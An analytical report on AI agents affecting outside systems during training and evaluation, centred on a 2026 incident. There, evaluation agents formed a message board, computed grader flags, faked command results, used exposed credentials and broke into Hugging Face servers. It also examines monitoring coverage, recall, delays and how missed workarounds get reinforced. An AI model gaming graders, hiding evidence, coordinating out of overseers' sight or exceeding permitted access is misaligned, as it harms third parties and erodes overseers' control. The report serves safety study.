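Five of the eleven cases occurred during training, according to published accounts. In three of these five (ROME, the exposed token and the public chatbot), agents contacted systems outside the developer. These three cases show that side effects on outside systems happen during training, but they are far too few to estimate a rate.

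Three tasks were definitely blocked, and the same file was missing from two of them. Blocked tasks explain only some of the cases. ROME's mining was unrelated to a missing file, and the agents on the German wiki seem to have been trying to get faster answers to tasks they could already work on.

The July evaluation provides stronger evidence about blocked tasks. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety and helped investigate the break-in, also found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

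Some unsolved tasks may only have been very difficult, and agents worked on unsolved tasks for longer. The factor of 47 may therefore partly reflect the extra time they had to search for a workaround. It also comes from cybersecurity exercises, so it may not apply to spreadsheets.

Most of the known tasks in this group were ordinary office or research work. Agents tried to steal access keys and used other people's credentials during these tasks, so developers cannot assume that only hacking exercises need strong isolation. This does not show that ordinary tasks are riskier per episode, because if most training episodes involve search or software work, most side effects could come from such work even at a very low rate. By contrast, the evaluation incidents Anthropic found in its logs all came from cybersecurity exercises.

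There were two kinds of unplanned connection. On 8 May and 20 September, the agents were supposed to have no internet access but could reach a service that might provide it. The agents on the German wiki were supposed to read the web, but the controls also let them write to some sites. A developer who assumed that agents reading the web could do no damage would miss the second kind.

### Whether variety makes side effects more likely

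A run with more distinct environments has more chances to include a flaw. The OpenAI cases support this for flaws in tasks, because the missing resources were specific to each task. The first task lacked Google Drive files, and the next two lacked a protein database. In another training task, an agent had to post to a locally hosted social media site and give the post a particular update time. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent gained administrator control of its machine and changed the time another way.

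OpenAI's explanation, that scale and small misconfigurations make it hard to keep every task solvable, also fits this argument. But the company does not report what share of tasks is faulty, and its explanation combines two kinds of flaw with different effects. A wrong link affects one task, while an infrastructure failure can make thousands of tasks unsolvable at once. Using more varied tasks therefore adds independent chances of a wrong link, but may add few of an infrastructure failure.

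The ways out were much less varied than the faulty tasks. Agents with different problems used the same package store, and many of those with web access went through the same central controls. A side effect on an outside system needs both an agent that looks for a way out and a way out that works:

chance of a side effect ≈ chance that a shared way out exists × chance that at least one agent tries it

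Suppose the shared way out exists in one training run in ten, one task in 1,000 is broken, and agents look for a way out in one in 100 attempts at a broken task. A run with 85,267 tasks, the number in DeepSeek-V3.2's agent training, would contain about 85 broken ones. With 16 attempts per task, agents would look for a way out about 14 times on average. It is practically certain that they would look at least once, so the chance of a side effect is about 10%, the same as the chance that the way out exists.

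If the same 1.36 million episodes used only ten tasks, there would be a 1% chance that at least one task was broken, and the chance of a side effect would be about 0.1%. Greater task variety makes a side effect about 100 times as likely in this example, but it cannot raise the chance above 10%, because all the agents depend on the same way out.

The calculation assumes that agents look for a way out only when a task is broken, which was not true of ROME. It also assumes that all environments share a single route out. If each environment had its own network settings, any of which could contain a mistake, more variety would increase the chance of finding a way out as well as the chance of a broken task. The cases therefore support the claim that variety matters, but they also suggest that a developer could reduce the risk from all its environments by securing the few services they share.

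### The limits of case reports

Some cases are much easier to notice than others, and so more likely to become known. Traffic from ROME's agents triggered a firewall because it looked like cryptocurrency mining. Many of the packages at RubyGems had "oai" in their names, and roughly half of the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. Agents that left no such traces might have caused side effects that nobody could attribute to a developer.

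Search methods also affect which cases are found. The Nightingale researchers asked an AI model what kinds of website might accept edits from agents with limited web access, and its suggestions included early wikis. They then found agents on a wiki. After the report came out, Fortune (2026) described activity on 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more. A rise in known cases after September could therefore reflect more searching rather than more side effects.

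Case reports also leave out uneventful episodes. A developer has little reason to write about an agent that met a broken link and reported that it could not finish. We therefore cannot use the cases to work out how much a broken task raises the risk of side effects. Suppose half of all side effects came from episodes with broken tasks. Those episodes would be 999 times as risky as the others if they made up one in 1,000 of all episodes, but only nine times as risky if they made up one in ten.

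The published counts are not enough to calculate how often these actions occur per episode. OpenAI identified 27 cases in which a model in training left itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints, but the news reports do not give the number of episodes OpenAI checked. The wiki's 15,000 edits are not a count of episodes, because one agent could make several edits. Axios writes of thousands of agents, which is a rough count with no total to compare it with.

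Much of the evidence depends on what developers choose to disclose. The edits to the wiki and the packages at RubyGems left public records, so outsiders could establish that the side effects happened, but only OpenAI can establish whether the agents were in training. OpenAI states that the events of early May happened in training, but the supporting records are its own. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in covered roughly a week in July, Nolan reports, so it did not check the May events.

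OpenAI's new rules for reporting misalignment should make more cases public, but they are voluntary. Fried and Sabin report that the company plans to disclose simple cases within six business days, while complex ones involving third parties will generally take longer. Side effects on other organisations' systems may therefore be among the last cases it discloses.

Developers can also disagree with outsiders about which cases deserve a report. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an evaluation in May. According to Willison, Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. If other developers apply the same standard to training, they will not publish most of the harmless side effects needed to estimate a rate.

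## How one rare action becomes many

The simplest estimate of how many harmful actions to expect multiplies the number of episodes by a fixed rate and assumes that episodes don't affect one another. Training can break both assumptions. One rare, unintended action can become hundreds if it earns reward, which makes it more likely in later episodes, or if agents that can reach the same service share their discoveries.

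### Rewarded workarounds

In a hypothetical group of sixteen attempts at a broken task, which no agent can complete as intended, fifteen fail and receive a reward of 0. In the sixteenth, the agent gets the answer through a flaw in the environment and receives a reward of 1. Under GRPO, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the workaround has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If four of the sixteen attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only +1.73, so the update reinforces a successful attempt most strongly when it is the only one in the group.

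If no agent finds a workaround, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so a broken task scored this way can teach the model only a workaround.

Training reinforces an action in this way only if the action helps the agent score. The cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's agents probably did not help. An action that has no effect on the score should be about as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, so the updates for and against it should roughly cancel out.

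OpenAI found that training had rewarded workarounds by the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it couldn't see but could test by sending inputs and comparing the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, and from there it gained access to the program itself. It copied the program into its submission and received a positive reward. Training also rewarded the agent that took administrator control of its machine to change the time on a social media post.

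To see whether such behaviour had become more common, OpenAI searched records of past training for signs of it in the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they act. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the break-in, although most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in the version history of code. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents also probed their environments more and more. According to OpenAI's summary, they mostly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of their tools.

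The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level in the run that OpenAI examined, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the total could miss this change. If one in 1,000 episodes contained unauthorised messages throughout a run, and the share of those that were serious grew from 1% to 20%, serious cases would become twenty times as common without any change in the total.

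OpenAI published charts of these trends, but its text and captions do not include the starting and ending rates or the number of episodes behind each point. In the caption for probing, OpenAI says only that the chart covers "some part of training". The rates could therefore have doubled or risen a thousandfold. Most of the probing may also have stayed inside the environment, in which case it would not count as a side effect.

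The charts also don't establish the cause. OpenAI says that reinforcement may have contributed to the main model's later behaviour, but it reports no comparison run in which workarounds received no reward. Longer episodes could also have raised the rate per episode, because they give an agent more time to probe. OpenAI trained this model to be persistent, so its episode lengths would be worth checking.

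### What a rising rate adds up to

The size of the increase matters a great deal. Suppose the rate starts at p₀ and grows by the same percentage with every episode until it is g times as high at the end of the run. The expected count is then:

expected count = N × p₀ × (g − 1) ÷ ln g

where N is the number of episodes and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to five million episodes with a starting rate of one in a million.

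| Rate at the end of the run | Change over the run (g) | Expected count | Share in the last tenth of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Falls 100-fold | 1.07 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | None | 5 | 10% |
| 1 in 500,000 | Doubles | 7.2 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Rises 10-fold | 20 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Rises 100-fold | 107 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Rises 1,000-fold | 723 | 50% |

A constant rate gives 5 side effects, and a rate that rises a hundredfold over the run gives about 107. Only about ten of the 107 would come in the first half, so a developer who noticed them and stopped the run halfway would prevent more than 90% of the total. The chance of at least one side effect hardly changes, because it is already 99.3% at the constant rate.

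A much rarer action may never occur during training. At a constant rate of one in 100 million episodes, 95% of runs with five million episodes would not contain it. Training cannot directly reinforce an action that no agent has taken, but it can reinforce a more common behaviour that sometimes leads to that action.

For example, suppose agents probe their environment in one episode in 1,000, and one probe in 100,000 ends in a break-in. A break-in then happens in one episode in 100 million. If training makes probing a hundred times as common by the end of the run, and the share of probes that end in a break-in stays the same, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.05 to 1.07. The chance of at least one rises from 4.9% to 66%, even though no break-in has earned a reward. The trend in probing therefore matters for side effects even if nearly all of the probing was harmless.

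### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in is the best-documented case of the second process, in which agents share what they find. It happened during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Each agent receives software with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a flag, a piece of text that proves the agent got in.

An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. During that training, the unplanned message board and internet route in Artifactory were open. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day.

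OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in separate containers. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents used the same store, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI, about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the messages.

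The agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which allowed them to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had this general cheat within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team. Submitting the calculated flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained each flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

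Agents therefore spent the following days looking for ways to make the cheat appear legitimate. Some hoped to find files on Hugging Face that showed how the grader worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return their own files. Another agent repeated this and posted instructions.

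Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

This rise happened because of what the agents read. Reinforcement cannot explain it, because an evaluation does not change the model. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, METR found that 97 expressed interest in information about the grader or in access to it, and 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. AI agents classified the sample and METR did not check their work in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

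Messages from other agents could also weaken an agent's restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because those systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but METR found that ethical doubts very rarely limited what agents did.

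### What sharing does to the probabilities

If there were 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, 3.5% joined the attack. This figure is a poor estimate of how often an isolated agent would attack Hugging Face, because most of the agents that joined used a method they had not found themselves.

Sharing also makes long chains of unlikely steps much easier to complete. In a hypothetical three-step attack, an agent might have a one-in-100 chance of working out each step. An agent on its own would complete all three about once in a million attempts, so 1,200 isolated agents would have about a 0.1% chance of completing the attack even once. If they all try each step and post their solutions on a shared board, at least one agent is practically certain to solve each step, and the full attack becomes available to all of them.

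Agents on the July board also ran experiments that would have made no sense for an agent working alone. Some set up scripts to report how the grader worked, but only after they had submitted their answers and could no longer use the information themselves. Others agreed to risk their own task so that the rest could learn something. Testing agents in isolation would not reveal how often they take actions like these.

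An agent's discoveries can remain available to other agents after its episode ends. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, another internal model in a separate test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. If agents share storage, their episodes are not independent, even when the agents run one after another.

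The two processes could strengthen each other during training. An agent that found an answer on a shared board would earn a reward, which would make later agents more likely to look for a board and post on it. OpenAI found rare cases in training in which agents without a collaboration tool communicated through improvised channels, and says training then reinforced this behaviour. It thinks the behaviour began with legitimate training in teamwork. Agents often left a note as a memory aid or to test a system, and other agents that found it realised they could reply.

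In *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, Willison (2026) suspected that the training of a new model was key to what went wrong. OpenAI's later account supports a link, since the main model had trained while the unplanned channels were open and its agents found a new one about a day after evaluations resumed. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board. Of the transcripts METR received that mentioned the board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. We don't know how many agents were launched with each model, so we cannot tell whether the research model was more likely to join, or whether its training was the reason. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

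### Impossible tasks and long attempts

The agents on the board mostly discussed the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The share of tasks that are impossible to solve as intended may be higher. METR cites an estimate from the ExploitGym team that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, however the model obtained it. A developer who looks only for tasks with no successes will therefore miss some of the broken ones.

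OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer, and the share of agents that joined the message board rose with reasoning effort. More time alone could explain this increase, since each further action is another chance to find the board.

Agents may also have become more willing to break rules as they ran out of permitted ideas. OpenAI says that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time, which would mean that longer runs raise the chance of each action breaking a rule as well as the number of actions. A shorter time limit would help whether or not this happens, but it would make the evaluation less useful for measuring what a model can do. If agents do become less restrained when they are stuck, giving them an acceptable way to stop could help without limiting them to shorter tasks.

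### A rare confluence or a likely one

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. If each had an independent one-in-100 chance of arising in an evaluation, all three would occur together in one in a million evaluations.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the combination was "not a coincidence" because its parts caused one another. A persistent agent with an impossible task has a reason to search its environment, and can find a service that other agents use. Developers want persistent models, and they cannot keep every impossible task out of training and evaluation. On this view, many attempts and shared successes together make an incident likely.

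The record of the message boards favours the second view. Agents had built one in Artifactory before July. After OpenAI wiped it, they built another within about a day of the evaluations restarting. About five hours later, an agent started the main board without knowing that the other existed. Because agents started two boards in one evaluation, starting one was not rare under those conditions. The two boards are weaker evidence about other developers' models, because both involved the same model and the same package store.

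OpenAI's explanation fits the break-in itself somewhat better. The break-in required both exposed credentials with write access to Hugging Face and previously unknown flaws in how the site handled datasets. Participation was still about 20% before an agent found the first flaw. But agents found other flaws later the same day, so the attack did not depend entirely on one lucky discovery.

OpenAI launched only tens of thousands of agents in this case, whereas a training run may have millions of episodes. An action with a rate of one in a million would probably not have occurred among 50,000 isolated agents, since the expected count would be 0.05. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence that very rare actions appear if a developer runs enough episodes, but much stronger evidence that an action can stop being rare once agents are stuck, have plenty of time and can learn from one another.

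### How the rate can fall

Reinforcement can also make side effects less common, depending on what the grader rewards. If a grader detected the one workaround among sixteen attempts at a broken task and gave it 0, the same reward as the other fifteen, the update would neither encourage nor discourage it. A reward of −1 instead would give the workaround an advantage of about −3.9 and make it less likely. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so that honest attempts can succeed too.

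Penalties work only when the grader notices the workaround. If the grader gives −1 to workarounds it catches and +1 to those it misses, a workaround earns a negative reward on average as long as the grader catches more than half. Missed workarounds are still rewarded, so training may favour ones that are harder to detect. The LessWrong commentary raises this concern, and agents in July already had an interest in hiding evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained command results that agents had deliberately faked, all in small tests. A falling rate of detected workarounds could therefore overstate the improvement.

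A penalty also has little direct effect on an action that occurs five times in five million episodes. A developer would have more examples to penalise by targeting the probing that sometimes comes before the action. The benefit would depend on whether the model learned to respect limits in general or only to avoid the kinds of probing that the grader penalised.

Repairing broken tasks removes opportunities to reinforce workarounds. Suppose rewarded workarounds on broken tasks caused all of the hundredfold rise in the earlier example, and the growth rate is proportional to the number of such tasks. Repairing 90% of these tasks would reduce the rise from 100-fold to about 1.6-fold, and the expected count from 107 to about 6. The starting rate might also fall. But because the growth compounds, even a few tasks that keep rewarding workarounds could have a large effect over a long training run.

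In preliminary tests on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, without further training. That would make a first discovery less likely, but it might do less to limit the damage once one agent had posted a working method. OpenAI is therefore also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which addresses the spread of such methods.

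Separating the services that agents use would limit the spread even if the model stayed the same. After the break-in, OpenAI began to isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that high-risk containers can reach. It had tried partial measures on 5 and 6 July, removing the shared credentials from new workloads and blocking the known vulnerable paths in Artifactory, but agents still built the new board two days later. They needed only the basic permissions for installing packages, because the store let each agent see folders that others had created.

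## How much of training is monitored, and how quickly

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' first message board about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the activity continued. How much monitoring can limit rare side effects depends on four quantities:

- **Coverage** is the share of episodes that a monitor or a person examines.
- **Recall** is the share of real side effects in those episodes that the monitor finds.
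- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless episodes that it flags.
- **Delay** is the time between an action and the moment when somebody, or an automatic control, stops the activity.

### Five side effects in five million episodes

At a rate of one in a million, a training run of five million episodes contains five side effects on average. A developer who reads a random 1% of the episodes reads 50,000 of them, but has only a 4.9% chance of seeing any of the five. If side effects are independent, the formula is:

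chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − coverage × recall)^(number of side effects)

For a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful episode, coverage multiplied by recall must be about 45%. Even readers who never missed anything would have to read 2.25 million episodes. That is far too many for people, so developers use AI models as monitors.

An automated monitor could read every episode. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would almost certainly find at least one side effect, but only four or five of its roughly 5,000 alerts would be real. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 21 working weeks to check them all.

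A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so reviewers could easily miss a real one. Anthropic had a similar problem with its checks on training environments. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The combined recall of the monitor and the reviewer is therefore what matters.

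The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the monitor judges whole episodes or single actions. If it judged each action separately, with the same 0.1% rate, and each episode had 200 actions, it would flag about 18% of harmless episodes, or about 900,000 instead of 5,000.

A second, more thorough monitor can reduce the number of alerts people have to read. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 4 real and 50 false alerts would remain. The improvement would be smaller if the two monitors tended to make the same mistakes.

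False alarms are much less of a burden if nobody has to read them. If the monitor automatically ended every flagged episode, the run would lose 5,000 of its five million episodes. But if most of the false alarms came from a few kinds of task, such as security exercises, the model could lose much of its training on those tasks.

### What a late alarm can still prevent

A monitor that examines an episode after it has ended cannot prevent a side effect in that episode, but it can prevent repeats if the developer then stops the run or removes a cause that would lead to more of them.

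For example, all five side effects might come from one open network connection, which the developer closes as soon as the monitor flags a case. With full coverage, 90% recall and no delay, the average number of side effects would fall from 5 to about 1.1. The first would always happen, and the second would happen only if the monitor missed the first. If coverage were only 1%, the average would fall only to 4.9. If the five side effects had separate causes, removing one cause would not prevent the other four side effects.

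Delay matters most when a shared flaw causes many side effects. A run of five million episodes over 30 days completes about 6,900 episodes an hour. If the flaw caused a side effect in one episode in 1,000, a delay of one hour would allow about 7 more side effects, one day about 167, and eleven days about 1,800. The number could grow faster if agents shared their methods, as they did in July.

A developer can also undo changes to the model after a late discovery. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview and rolled back three days of work, returning to a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour. But a rollback cannot undo a request that an agent has already sent to somebody else's server.

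Some problems are hard to recognise in any single episode. Hundreds of notes left in a package store by agents with unrelated tasks amount to a message board, but each note on its own looks like clutter. A monitor that judges episodes one at a time could rate every note as minor and never raise a serious alert.

Counting across episodes would reveal the pattern even if every message looked harmless. If one episode in 10,000 normally left a stray file in the store, the run above would produce about two such files in three hours. In July, 53 agents posted on the new board within three hours of its first message, which would be practically impossible by chance at that rate. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as a reason to escalate a case, and to monitor for unusual volumes of network traffic.

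### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI lists several warnings in its technical report on the incident. The table shows what staff noticed at the time and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board or its significance |
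| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network services | Responders traced it to agents in the ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package store failed, an alert led responders to signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
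| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the store's credentials | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

In May and June, the problem was more a failure to respond to warnings than a failure to detect them. On 27 June, responders recognised that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network. Agents had obtained administrator credentials the day before and kept using that access for another week. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

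Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might have exposed the administrator access eight days sooner, but it might not have prevented the break-in, because agents used a different flaw to reach the internet after the rebuild. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to either keep the evaluation stopped until it understood why agents were looking for a way out, or isolate the agents from the store altogether.

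Detection was much slower in July. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came eleven days later, on 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, and the company had announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The 19 July alert came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

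OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the evaluation, ExploitGym. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had shut down all known workloads of the research model's family by 23 July. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. A developer that wants to respond within minutes therefore needs to know where every copy of a model is running.

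California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without the monitoring needed to protect the public, and that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The warnings show that some staff knew agents were getting past their restrictions, but not whether anyone could have foreseen an attack on another company.

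### What OpenAI monitored before July

OpenAI's main tool for finding misbehaviour inside episodes is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI models read an agent's reasoning and actions. On 26 August, the company described how widely it had used this tool in a technical report and a blog post. The technical report says that earlier monitoring focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads", which include training and evaluation. The blog post says that OpenAI had monitored many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not the evaluations in which the break-in happened.

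The technical report suggests that OpenAI monitored little of its training, while the blog post suggests it monitored a lot. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), supports the blog post's account. It lists frontier training runs as one of two priorities for monitoring, but says the monitors did not cover all training runs that involved tools. None of the three gives the share of episodes that were monitored, so "many" runs could mean a fifth or four-fifths.

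The share of runs monitored is also a poor substitute for the share of episodes monitored. If a developer monitors every episode in half of its runs, with 90% recall, a run with five side effects has about a 50% chance of producing a genuine alert, because each run is either monitored completely or not at all. If the developer instead spreads the same amount of monitoring across all runs, by monitoring a random half of the episodes in each, the chance is about 95%.

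According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a system based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews tens of millions of interactions of the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic is not covered, mainly in custom or local setups. The system receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its tools, and passes only apparent problems to people.

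After reviewing one case, OpenAI rewrote a developer prompt whose wording had encouraged the unwanted behaviour. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

Monitoring coverage for coding agents is weak evidence of coverage for training. If a company monitored 99.9% of 20 million coding interactions and none of 50,000 evaluation agents, its overall coverage would be about 99.7%, but its monitors would miss everything the evaluation agents did. Separate figures for coding, training and evaluation would be more useful than a single total, especially if they also showed which agents had tools and reduced safeguards.

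### OpenAI's rules since August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. OpenAI's technical report states a wider goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has tools, but the August rule leaves out training and evaluation of weaker models.

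The new system first uses small classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions over the full sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, which helps explain why a developer might monitor only some of its runs.

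OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

If both limits held, up to an hour could pass between the monitors first flagging the activity and a pause. An hour would allow about 7 more side effects in the example of the shared flaw, compared with about 1,800 over eleven days. The real delay could be longer because the first 30 minutes begin only when the monitors flag the activity. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if staff do not respond to a page.

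The rule for when to pause may matter more than the speed of the alert. On 27 June, staff had an alert and an explanation of its cause, but they let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the activity that triggered a top-priority alert should stop unless staff can show that the alert is false.

Such a rule is practical only if false top-priority alerts are rare. In the earlier example, 5,000 false alarms over 30 days would be about one every nine minutes. If staff needed the full half-hour for each, they would have three or four open at any time and might have to pause runs constantly. If only one in 100 of those alarms had top priority, staff would get fewer than two top-priority alarms a day. OpenAI's August announcements give neither the false-alarm rate nor the recall of the new system.

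OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the initial activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers was on 11 July, about three days after agents reached the internet. The claim could therefore hold even if the monitor had taken up to two days to page the team, which would still have left time to stop the attack.

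Testing a monitor on a known incident is likely to overstate how well it would detect a new one. OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve the recall of the monitor that searched past episodes for similar behaviour. It does not specify whether the monitor behind the July claim received the same improvements. If so, OpenAI tested that monitor on behaviour it had been tuned to find, and the result is weak evidence of its recall for unfamiliar side effects.

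The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when the article was published.

### Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations and training

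Anthropic also monitored its internal coding agents more closely than its evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July happened in April, about three months before the search that found them. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the search began. The search missed the January break-in, which went unnoticed until August.

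Checking only a sample of runs makes such delays likely. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search involved a break-in, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic has not said how large its usual samples are, but even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier designed to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A review after the event can only prevent repeats, but the classifier can also prevent the first side effect if it recognises the behaviour.

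Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, then deployed a similar classifier in them, adapted so that training would not give the model an incentive to avoid the monitor. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer version of the classifier. Anthropic expanded its monitoring of most other internal use of agents based on its leading models after the event.

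A developer can also examine environments before any agent uses them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some would never let an agent reach an outside system, so the 10% doesn't measure how common network flaws were.

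Even when a monitor reads most transcripts, its recall, the share of real cases it catches, remains uncertain. In a project on automated alignment research, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 monitor about 1,600 transcripts of agents at work, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. The company was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning still tended to reveal such attempts. If all 39 were real, there were about 43 cases at 90% recall, or 78 at 50%.

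Tests before release cannot replace monitoring during training. Anthropic says that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its cybersecurity incidents. It also says that reinforcement learning becomes harder to monitor as models advance.

### METR's planned assessments

METR's two planned assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could provide some of the missing numbers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), one will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and METR can decide what to investigate and how. The other will examine whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. The scope of the second was still under discussion on 18 November, two days after the agreements were signed. ITPro describes the reports as still to come.

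In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. To assess the monitoring, they would most need access to episodes that the monitors did not flag, because reviewing alerts alone can show how many were false but not how many side effects the monitors missed.

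METR could estimate recall by adding episodes with known side effects to the records and counting how many the monitors flag. If the monitors flagged 90 of 100, the 95% interval for recall would be about 82% to 95%, assuming the test cases resembled real ones. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would take a much larger sample, because even 10,000 harmless episodes would produce only about ten false alarms.

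## Whether training causes more side effects than deployment

Deployed agents usually work on real files and accounts, while many training episodes run in containers without a deliberate outside connection. Deployed agents therefore have more opportunities to cause side effects. But developers train unfinished models with fewer safeguards, so an agent in training may be more likely to act harmfully when it does reach a real system. The comparison depends on the same three quantities in each setting:

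side effects = episodes × exposure × rate given exposure

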